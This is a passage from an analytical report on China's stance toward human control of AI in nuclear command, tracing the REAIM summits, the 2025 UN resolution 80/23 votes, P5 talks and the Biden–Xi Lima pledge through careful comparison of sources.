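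The clause is weaker than its source, a 2022 statement in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote that "we will maintain" human control. In Seoul the participants invited one another to stress that maintaining it is crucial, without specifying who must do so. Most of the 61 endorsers have no nuclear weapons, so for them the clause expresses an opinion about how other countries should behave. It repeated existing policy for the three Western powers.

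If China had endorsed the Seoul document, it would have accepted for the first time the broad wording, which calls for human control over actions that inform and carry out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted only human control over the decision itself. China may have accepted the principle but disliked the broader scope. Other explanations are possible, because the nuclear clause was a small part of what China declined in Seoul.

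The rest of the Blueprint was more demanding than the Call to Action. Its endorsers acknowledged six principles, including that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that relevant personnel should be able to explain and trace an AI system's outputs. They committed to discussing testing protocols, national oversight and legal frameworks, and encouraged states to share good practice. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Lee that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action".

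Other passages should have suited Beijing. The endorsers supported capacity-building in developing countries, which China had promoted in a General Assembly resolution that July. They also recognised that states have different security concerns, and that controls on military AI should not undermine equitable access to civilian AI.

Paragraph 19 may have been less welcome to China. In it, the endorsers acknowledged existing initiatives on military AI, including the American Political Declaration, but did not mention the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which Xi had announced in October 2023 and which Chinese officials cite as their framework for the whole subject. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably have seen the paragraph as giving Washington's text a status that Beijing's lacked. This is a guess from the wording, and the Chinese officials who spoke publicly about the summit did not raise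 the point.

### Who else stayed out

*U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) reports that 96 countries attended, 61 endorsed and 30 declined, although 96 less 61 leaves 35. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) confirms the 61 endorsements and puts more than 90 states at the ministerial meeting, so the uncertainty is about attendance. Most press reports said "about 30" countries declined.

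India and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons, also attended without endorsing, while Ukraine endorsed. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that the hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Three of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint and a fourth was not invited, so at most five were among the thirty or so that declined. At least twenty-five of those governments therefore had no nuclear command system to protect. Some may have disliked the nuclear clause on principle, as others had in 2023, but many presumably objected to something else or preferred not to commit themselves yet. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research told Lee that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off.

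Many other governments at the Seoul summit also declined to endorse the document, so China's absence from the list of endorsers is weak evidence of its motives. Reporters singled out China because of its size and its rivalry with the United States. The nuclear clause was probably not the main obstacle for most of the governments that did not endorse it.

### What Beijing said about Seoul

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs commented the day after the Seoul summit closed. In its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), the broadcaster Dragon TV asked for details of China's attendance. Mao replied that military uses of AI affect world peace and that countries should agree on standards through dialogue. She said China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and explained its principles, which include developing AI for good and upholding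 multilateralism. She added that these principles were well recognised by other parties and that China would remain "open and constructive".

Neither the question nor Mao's answer mentioned the Blueprint or nuclear weapons. The published transcript also has questions from Reuters, AFP and the Japanese broadcaster NHK, all on other subjects. Fox News (2024) later wrote that Mao had been "pressed for details" of the summit and had not explained the decision. Mao did not explain it, but nobody in the transcript asks why China did not endorse the Blueprint.

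Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation and is deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, had spoken at the summit. According to the state news agency's account, relayed in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma called on all countries, "especially the major powers", to use military AI prudently, respect each other's security concerns and avoid an arms race. Ma also urged them to assess risks, train personnel and manage different kinds of system according to their level of risk.

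Much of this resembles the Blueprint, which also covers training, safeguards and the danger of an arms race. Ma's emphasis on other countries' security concerns is more distinctively Chinese, and Beijing often uses such language about American military deployments near its borders. The state news agency's account, as Global Times relays it, contains no criticism of the Blueprint.

Global Times complained that foreign media, Reuters in particular, had "hyped" China's absence from the list, but it did not dispute the absence or explain it. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer a request for comment from AFP. Some Western analysts inferred that China wanted freedom to compete with the United States in military AI, or that it preferred texts made at the United Nations. Both explanations are plausible, but Chinese officials confirmed neither after the summit.

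### A headline about a ban

Fortune's website ran AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) under that headline, which is wrong on several counts. The article itself is more accurate. AFP called the text a non-binding declaration in the first sentence and later noted that it set out no penalties for violations.

In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, the endorsers say that human control is crucial, but they accept no legal duty, so the paragraph is not a ban. "Refuses" is also too definite a word for a government missing from a REAIM list, since it can leave its name off without stating a position on any clause. The Blueprint covers military AI as a whole, including data, legal reviews, training and explainability, so a government might decline it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

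AFP's quotation of the clause was also misleading. It shortened the text to human control "for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", omitting the words that limit the clause to actions critical to informing and executing decisions. A reader would think that China had rejected human control over everything to do with nuclear use.

An accurate headline would have been that China declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI that included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. China's decision still matters because the clause was prominent in coverage of the summit, and China could have issued its own statement supporting human control without endorsing the rest of the document. It made such a statement in Lima in November, in narrower terms.

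### A Coruña: the clause disappears and so do both powers

The organisers planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, but it was delayed until February 2026. The summit's document is titled "Pathways to Action" in REAIM's version and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) in the version from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which also lists the endorsers.

Support in A Coruña was much lower than in Seoul. Waldersee reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the text by the close of the summit. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reported 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the Spanish ministry's list had 45 by July. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom were the only nuclear-armed states on that list. For the first time, neither the United States nor China endorsed a REAIM document.

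The available explanations come from other people at the summit. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals will not observe them. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

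Tension between the United States and Europe may help explain why the United States stayed out and some of its partners hesitated, but it explains China's decision poorly, because China had already declined in Seoul, when transatlantic relations were better. Afina's point fits China more closely. Pathways to Action is the most practical of the three texts. It recommends keeping audit trails, naming a national official responsible for military AI, sharing information on oversight arrangements and exploring visits to relevant facilities. However, the recommendations on information and visits apply only where consistent with national security, so a secretive government would still have had considerable room to endorse the text.

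The A Coruña text omits the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons and does not mention them at all. Its closest passage says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with a degree of human involvement that depends on the circumstances. The endorsers described the text as building on the Seoul Blueprint and as a step towards putting its principles into practice. A government could therefore argue that the Seoul clause still applies among those that endorsed both documents, though that is a weak basis for a commitment.

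RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The commentary compares the text with the recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that grew out of the first summit. In September 2025 the commission had called for a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. RSIS's explanation is persuasive for a binding agreement but less so for the softer Seoul clause, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed only seventeen months earlier. The drafters may also have left the clause out because they were concentrating on procedures within defence ministries, and a sentence about nuclear strategy did not obviously fit.

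It is harder to explain China's decision in Seoul by the nuclear clause alone, because China also stayed out of the A Coruña document, which omitted that clause. The one document China joined, at The Hague, was the vaguest of the three. A general reluctance to accept detailed commitments on military AI would account for all three decisions. A change in China's relations with the hosts or with the United States might also account for them, and three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

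The endorsers in A Coruña also took note of two General Assembly resolutions on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored. They did not mention resolution 80/23, which France and the United Kingdom, both on Spain's list of endorsers, had voted against two months earlier.

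## The United Nations vote of 2025 on AI in nuclear command

In the autumn of 2025, Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to demand human control over nuclear command systems. China abstained and publicly explained why, which it had not done after declining to endorse the Seoul Blueprint.

### How Mexico built the draft

Mexico submitted its text to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which includes all 193 member states. The committee debates and votes on several dozen drafts each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again on those that pass, usually with a similar result.

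Mexico opened consultations in July 2025 and submitted its draft resolution, numbered L.56, on 15 October. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored it from the start, and ten more states joined them, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Kazakhstan and Kiribati still face the effects of nuclear tests on their territory.

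Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, observed in *First Committee Monitor*, its account of the debates, that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. They disagreed about what to do. *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025) reports that Mexico urged governments to avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, because talk of efficiency only encourages more efficient militarisation. The United States told the committee that it rejected "all attempts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI.

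Mexico revised the draft during the consultations, and three delegations commented on the result, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had given up much of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction. Switzerland also voted in favour and praised Mexico for improving the text's focus and balance. Japan valued the revisions but abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities.

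None of the three said which passages had changed. Some features of the final text, such as voluntary reporting and the national security exception, look like concessions to the nuclear powers, but Mexico may have included them from the beginning. When Mexico presented the draft in the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), it stressed that the text created no new process or mechanism and would cost the UN nothing. Egypt complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had turned their backs on the text despite Mexico's efforts to accommodate them.

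### The four operative paragraphs

The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23, with four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which it acts or makes requests.

The first of the four paragraphs contains the demand for human control and oversight of command systems, with or without AI. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase that appears in three of the four paragraphs and serves the same purpose as the caveat in the Seoul Blueprint.

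In the second, the Assembly asks nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and leaves any reporting to other forums voluntary. Under the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but the Assembly did not define the term, and India applies it to itself.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly stressed the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to reassure one another, such as exchanging information. It assigned this work to existing bodies, including the UN's disarmament forums and meetings of the parties to relevant treaties, but did not set a deadline or name a body to lead.

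In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. This was the only paragraph that took effect without further action by any government.

The resolution was particularly relevant to China because the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima pledge in the seventh paragraph of the preamble. Mexico could therefore present it as a continuation of something China had already said. Australia saw it that way and told the committee that the text supported the existing commitments of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

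The first operative paragraph of the 2025 resolution covers much more than the single decision in the Lima pledge, so a Chinese diplomat could reasonably have worried that a yes vote would broaden that pledge.

### The votes

Sources disagree about when the committee voted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 6 November. The UN's official record, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), places the vote at the 22nd meeting, on 31 October, and the transcript of that meeting confirms this date. The committee was still voting on other drafts on 6 November, which may explain the mistake.

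Delegations can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the committee votes on the whole text. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States requested the votes on L.56, and China did not. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

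| | First Committee, 31 October 2025 | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preambular paragraph 6, on the technical flaws of AI | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Operative paragraph 4, on the agenda for 2026 | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Resolution as a whole | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

China abstained on all three votes in the committee and again on the whole resolution in the Assembly. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it both times, as did Argentina, Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports that the Central African Republic cast the ninth vote against it in December. India and Pakistan abstained with China, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

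The vote broadly divided states that rely on nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, from those that do not. Of the 44 states that abstained in the committee, 41 have no nuclear weapons. They include all 29 NATO members other than France, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with Japan and South Korea. Most of those governments depend on American nuclear weapons for their protection, and they had reason not to embarrass Washington. Australia, an American ally that voted in favour, is an exception. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), written for RSIS, and *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, instead treat the vote as a split between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, which does not account for most of the abstentions.

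China does not depend on an ally for protection, so it did not share this motive. But so many states abstained, for such different reasons, that the vote alone is weak evidence of what Beijing thought.

China's decision not to vote against L.56 is more informative beside its other votes in the same session. China voted against a resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It also voted against Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, and told the committee that it would oppose two of the resolution's paragraphs on transparency, which it considers a voluntary matter. China was therefore willing to vote against nuclear resolutions, including those with wide support. Among the five nuclear-weapon states, it took the position least hostile to L.56.

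### What the paragraph votes add

In the sixth preambular paragraph, the Assembly expressed concern that the limitations of AI could produce "hallucinations" and misleading outputs, which could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could abstain on this paragraph and still believe that AI in nuclear command is risky. Switzerland abstained on it but voted for the resolution. It thought the paragraph confused general digital risks, such as intrusion, with flaws specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

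China could also have voted for L.56 as a whole while abstaining on a paragraph it disliked. It did so that afternoon with another draft, which set up a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. On L.56 it abstained on the whole text as well, so its reservations must have gone beyond the sixth preambular paragraph and the agenda item.

Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution but supported the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, so they were willing to continue the discussion even though they could not endorse the resolution. China abstained on both. The other four nuclear-weapon states tried to keep the subject off the agenda, while China neither opposed nor supported keeping it there. Some of these votes may have a more ordinary explanation. The United States has been asking sponsors to stop bringing the same nuclear resolutions back every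 year, and China may also have seen little use in another annual vote.

No state asked for a separate vote on the first operative paragraph, which demands human control, so the record does not show how many of the 44 abstaining states, or of those voting against, would have supported that demand by itself. China could have asked for such a vote and voted yes, or asked for one on the paragraph about Lima if it objected to the Assembly's use of its pledge, but it did neither.

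### China's explanation of vote

China's representative made a statement on four drafts after the vote, near the end of the meeting on 31 October. The transcript is in the UN's *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the substance is more reliable than the exact words.

China's representative began with points of agreement, saying that China supports a "people-centered" approach to military AI, recognises that military uses of AI carry risks, and has always ensured that nuclear weapons are safe, reliable and controllable. The representative also found "commendable elements" in the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks.

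China's representative objected that certain paragraphs, which the representative did not identify, "unduly emphasize" the security risks of military AI and "touch upon sensitive issues such as nuclear command control and communication systems". In China's view, the sponsors had therefore not adequately addressed the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states". The representative ended by confirming the three abstentions. These match the official list, but not every country's statement did. Pakistan told the same meeting that it had supported the agenda paragraph, but the list records it as abstaining.

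The objection about emphasis applies to the sixth preambular paragraph, and Switzerland, which supported the resolution, had a similar complaint. Mexico could probably have addressed it by rewriting a few lines. The argument is also slightly awkward for China, since ORF notes that Chinese strategic experts have raised concerns about relying too heavily on AI.

The objection about sensitivity is harder to meet, because nuclear command, control and communications systems are the resolution's subject and appear in its title. If Mexico had removed every paragraph that touched on them, the result would have been close to the Lima pledge. The objection is China's clearest statement about any of the wider wordings, and it supports the idea that Beijing will make a promise about the leader's decision but not about the systems around it.

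It is unclear from the statement why China considers that machinery sensitive. A diplomat could use the word to protect secrets, to keep the freedom to automate or to avoid outside questions. Governments also choose which reasons to give in public, and "sensitive" is a convenient one because it discourages further questions.

On L.56, China's representative did not object to human control as a principle, criticise Mexico, or argue that the General Assembly was the wrong place for the subject. A day earlier, by contrast, the Chinese delegation had called Japan's draft "heavily politicized" and complained that Japan had ignored its proposed amendments. China did not mention any amendments to L.56, so it is unclear whether it tried to change the text during the consultations.

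The Chinese representative did not mention Lima either, although this was an obvious chance to repeat the pledge. The Assembly had just quoted it, and the three Western powers restated the broad wording in their own explanation while voting no. The closest phrase in the Chinese statement is about keeping nuclear weapons controllable. That could mean human control of the decision, but it could equally mean protection against accidents, theft or an unauthorised launch, which is a much older concern. China returned to the Lima wording in its report to the NPT review conference six months later, so the omission in October does not suggest it had abandoned the pledge.

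### Whether China reasoned like the other nuclear powers

Mennesson and Harjani write that although China abstained, its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. The transcripts only partly support this.

China's position most resembles Russia's in calling the subject sensitive. But Russia also argued that the initiative was premature and that such discussions belonged mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and China made neither argument. China's complaint about emphasis resembles that of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, who thought the text did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. Both criticized the text's balance, though from opposite sides. The three Western powers did not mention the sensitivity of command systems in their explanation, and China did not claim that AI would improve those systems.

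The other four states had no common line of reasoning for China to share. China combined a milder version of the Western complaint with one part of the Russian one, and it praised the resolution's purpose, which neither Russia nor the three Western states had done. It is fairer to conclude that all five wanted to keep the Assembly from setting terms for their command systems, and that China was the least willing to be seen opposing the idea behind those terms.

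Russia, which voted no because it considered the discussion premature, will probably vote no again until it thinks the time has come. China abstained while praising the aim, which leaves it room to support a later text, although it has also said that the subject itself is a difficulty. Mexico may therefore find China easier to work with than Russia, but only if Mexico is prepared to narrow the draft towards the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would disappoint supporters such as Egypt, which already thought the text too weak.

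### After the resolution

The five nuclear-weapon states soon had an opportunity to act on the third operative paragraph at the NPT review conference, the kind of treaty meeting the Assembly had in mind. The conference closed in May 2026 without a common understanding on human control.

China's national report of April 2026 can serve as a rough test of its position on the second paragraph, though the government did not present the report as a response to the resolution. By repeating the Lima pledge, China came close to affirming that its command systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves, but it did not address human control of those systems. In its explanation of vote, China likewise made a commitment on the decision but did not address the systems.

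The fourth paragraph put the subject back on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The Assembly had not commissioned a study or set up an expert group to prepare for it, so any further text depended on Mexico or another government writing one. A revised draft would directly test China's two objections. If the sponsors toned down the language on the flaws of AI and China still abstained, the sensitivity of command systems would be the likelier obstacle. A separate vote on the demand for human control would be a better test, because China would have to take a position on that sentence alone.

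## Talks among the five nuclear powers and between Beijing and Washington

When Russia voted against resolution 80/23, it argued that such discussions belong mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states already hold regular talks with a rotating chair. These are called the P5 process, after the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are the same states. China has taken part from the beginning and chaired the talks from 2024 to 2025, but the five governments have published almost nothing about AI in connection with them. China made its only explicit pledge on human control of nuclear weapons in a meeting with the American president.

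### How the five meet

The British defence secretary proposed the talks in February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, and officials from the five powers first met in London in September 2009. According to documents in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of official papers on the treaty, the officials compared definitions of nuclear terms and exchanged information on doctrine. They also discussed how to verify disarmament and respond to nuclear accidents.

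One state chairs for a year or so, convenes the others and usually decides what to announce. The process has no secretariat and takes no votes, so a joint text needs the agreement of all five. In the early years the five agreed on long statements. Their 2012 statement from Washington covers verification, the test ban, fissile material, withdrawal from the treaty and a tour of an American risk-reduction centre. The public record has since become much thinner. Russia's release on a February 2024 meeting in Riyadh, as printed in the *Briefing Book*, gives only the date, the place and the participants.

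China's most visible contribution in those years was a glossary of nuclear terms, produced by a working group it led. The glossary is relevant to pledges that depend on vague words such as "control" and "involvement".

The leaders of the five nuclear powers issued their most prominent joint text on 3 January 2022, affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not mention AI. In the most relevant passage, each state commits to maintaining and strengthening its national measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A rule that no program may launch a weapon by itself could count as such a measure, but the leaders gave no details.

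Xi joined this statement on the same terms as the three Western leaders. China will therefore sign a joint text on nuclear risk with them, at least when the text is short, applies equally to all five and does not ask anyone to describe their forces. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. In April 2026, the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang still asked the five to reaffirm the statement, in the European Leadership Network's commentary series *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Jiang ranked political statements by one, two or all five states as the most urgent step available under current conditions. Jiang described AI as a source of miscalculation but did not propose a joint statement on human control.

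### AI on the agenda, chair by chair

| Chair | Term | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| France | To 2022 | The leaders' statement of January 2022 |
| United States | 2022–2023 | A meeting in Cairo in June 2023 on risk reduction, doctrine and policy |
| Russia | 2023–2024 | Meetings in Riyadh (February 2024) and Geneva (July 2024) |
| China | 2024–2025 | An experts' meeting in Dubai (December 2024) on nuclear doctrines |
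| United Kingdom | From September 2025 | Two meetings by December 2025, on doctrines, perceptions of risk and practical steps |

AI does not appear in any of these published accounts. This is only weak evidence that officials didn't discuss it, since a one-paragraph release leaves out most of a meeting and "risk reduction" could include AI. No government has confirmed that the five powers negotiated a text on human control.

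In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three Western powers' commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and said that a statement by all five powers would be very welcome.

The most direct report that the five had failed to agree comes from outside government, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains officials and hosts discreet talks. It helped run an online meeting of experts from the five countries on 24 June 2024. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) records the view that the five had been unable to agree on even a high-level declaration on human responsibility for decisions on nuclear use. The organisers did not say who had objected or whether anyone had circulated a draft. They attributed the five's caution about the subject to confidentiality, competition, a belief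 that the technology was immature and, in some cases, denial that there was any risk.

According to the same summary, the organisers thought a joint declaration achievable because the five had already made such statements "individually or as the P3" (the three Western powers). This is hard to accept in China's case, because it had made general statements about human control of weapons but not yet one specifically about nuclear weapons.

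China took over as chair after Russia's last meeting in the role, in Geneva on 23 July 2024. It convened experts from the five powers in Dubai on 4 December, eighteen days after the Lima pledge. According to China's release, the participants discussed nuclear doctrines candidly and considered the discussion timely for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Doctrine is a natural subject for a Chinese chair because it gives Beijing an opening to promote its proposed treaty on no first use.

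The Dubai meeting was also an opportunity for China to propose the Lima sentence to France, Russia and the United Kingdom. Beijing and Washington had already committed to it, and France and the United Kingdom had made a broader promise, so only Russia would have had to accept something new. The release does not indicate whether China tried. A day later, GCSP and its partner opened another expert meeting in Geneva. Participants there suggested that the "recently established experts track" of the official process should take up AI in nuclear command, so they probably did not believe that the officials in Dubai had already done so.

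The United Kingdom took over in September 2025. It wrote in its national report to the 2026 review conference that it had supported substantive exchanges and set up a network of young professionals from the five countries. But the commentary on the United Kingdom in the same European Leadership Network series describes the exchanges on doctrine as largely static, with formal presentations that do little to test how one state's posture looks to another. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted agreement on new risk-reduction measures, though both had recently become willing to discuss specific tools. It is unclear whether those tools included a pledge on AI.

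A later remark suggests that the talks had not got far. In December 2025 GCSP hosted American and Chinese specialists, and its summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), notes that no NPT meeting had substantively discussed the link between AI and nuclear matters. The participants named the P5 process as a possible place for cooperation, but their subject was mainly nuclear energy, so they may have been thinking of reactors more than weapons.

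After the review conference failed in May 2026, its president, Do Hung Viet, told an audience in Washington that disagreements among the five nuclear powers had been evident throughout. ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026) reports that Viet still considered continued engagement among them critical. If the order of the previous cycle holds, France will be the next chair.

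### What experts agreed unofficially

Unofficial talks among experts have gone much further. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, ran a project on AI and nuclear decision-making with US State Department funding. It commissioned surveys of the literature in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, then held two workshops. Experts from all five nuclear powers attended the second, where they played two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which one side believes its adversary has put AI into its nuclear command systems.

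Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reported that all five states stress human oversight of nuclear decisions and accept keeping a "human in the loop", though it was unclear how far they agreed on what that meant. All five also saw value in AI for early detection of threats, situational awareness and decision support, which the broad wording covers but the decision wording does not. Saltini recommended that the five quickly agree on a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into nuclear command. For less risky models, Saltini proposed that governments pursue human control in bilateral talks while unofficial experts worked on the technical means of assuring it.

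Su presented the Chinese part of the research in March 2024 at a panel in Vienna co-hosted by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). According to VCDNP's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command had grown sharply since 2017 and covered decision support, early warning, targeting and autonomous strike. Chinese experts agreed that AI should only support command at the strategic level and that humans should make the final decision. The government also emphasised human control but did not apply the principle specifically to nuclear weapons.

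According to Su, Chinese specialists already agreed on the principle that Xi accepted for nuclear weapons in Lima eight months later. The pledge was new as an official position, but Beijing probably did not have to overrule an expert community that favoured automated launch.

The other main series of meetings is the Normandy P5 Initiative, which GCSP runs with the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. It takes its name from a 2019 manifesto by Nobel peace laureates and others. At a Geneva roundtable in December 2023, the organisers held one session on AI in nuclear command, and found the discussion useful enough to make the topic the theme of the following year's work. At the online meeting in June 2024, participants worried most about AI shortening the time a leader has to decide. They also noted that the officials briefing the leader might rely on AI.

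The Geneva roundtable of December 2024 produced the most detailed list of ideas. According to GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts welcomed both the Seoul Blueprint and the Lima pledge, and held that a human should always make decisions on nuclear use. They also proposed:

- adding terms on AI to the five powers' glossary of nuclear terms
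- a crisis channel for doubts about, or malfunctions in, AI systems
- reviews by each state of its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use
- joint guidelines against systems that might start a pre-emptive strike on the basis of a prediction.

China led work on the original glossary, so the first of these would be an easy place for it to start. Officials could discuss what "human control" means without disclosing how any system works.

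The two organisers' accounts of this meeting differ on the military use of AI. GCSP lists as an observation that neural networks, the type of AI behind today's large language models, should not be used in military systems at all, least of all nuclear ones. This would forbid much of what armed forces are now developing. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) allows for "probabilistic AI" in threat detection if there is another source of information to compare it with. The accounts also differ on transparency, which GCSP calls critical and the Strategic Foresight Group considers ideal but hard to achieve without verification that is impractical in the short term.

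These discrepancies are a reason to be careful with any claim that experts from the five "agreed". GCSP noted that participants had expressed several conflicting views and that its summary was not a consensus document. The Strategic Foresight Group's first principle is that human operators should control all nuclear decisions, including how to assess the output of AI decision-support systems. This is much closer to the broad wording than to the Lima pledge. Chinese experts took part in the roundtable, but neither organiser attributes positions by country, so the texts don't show whether the Chinese participants supported this principle.

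### From the 2023 summit to Lima

In November 2023, Chinese and American officials met in Washington for consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. Later that month, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The two governments therefore had two channels in which they might have discussed AI in nuclear command.

China and the United States first used the AI channel in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council director for technology and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China thus gave the talks to the diplomats who manage relations with the United States, while its arms control department handled the NPT and the summit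 in Seoul.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States described the talks as "candid and constructive" and China described them as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

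The United States had apparently asked China to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans, and China had refused. GZERO's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), published during the Seoul summit, reports that the White House had earlier disclosed the refusal. It quotes Tarun Chhabra, the technology director at the National Security Council, who had said that summer that all countries should "sign up" to keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions. This is an American account of a private exchange, and GZERO does not give the wording that China turned down. If the account is accurate, China changed its position within a few months, when it accepted roughly the same narrow point in Lima.

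On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had put off a new round of consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. A spokesperson blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own territory, and said the United States would have to respect China's core interests before talks could resume. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example of refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

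China suspended only the bilateral consultations. Six days after announcing the suspension, it met with the United States and the other three nuclear powers in Geneva at the last P5 meeting of Russia's term as chair, and then took over the chair. Beijing was therefore willing to keep discussing nuclear matters in a group that included Washington, though those discussions may have had little substance.

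The bilateral consultations had not resumed when Biden and Xi made their pledge in Lima on 16 November. Both governments presented the pledge as a matter of AI, which may have made it easier for China to agree, since it could treat the pledge as part of the AI dialogue without reopening arms control talks. Neither government's account of the meeting explains how officials negotiated the pledge, or why China accepted something it had reportedly declined that summer.

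The pledge began with strong political support but had almost no mechanism for carrying it out. It did not commit the two governments to further meetings, and according to the Asia Society, the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington two months later. The State Department's post for emerging technology also disappeared. The Asia Society still described the pledge as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

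Almost a year after the Lima pledge, Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considered it an important signal but found that the newer AI policies of both governments did not address nuclear command. They foresaw no further steps in the short term and thought it unrealistic to expect Beijing and Washington to limit AI in their command systems, even if they kept the pledge.

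### The pledge after Biden

Events in 2025 supported that forecast. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, and in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House presents the outcome as a deal on trade, fentanyl and rare earths. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, states in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue after Geneva.

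The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Zhu (2026) reports in the state-run China Daily article *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that the leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI. They also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. But the two governments seem to be using the phrase for their relations as a whole, so it does not show that the suspended nuclear consultations have resumed. A month earlier, Jiang had urged both sides to use the summit to resume them.

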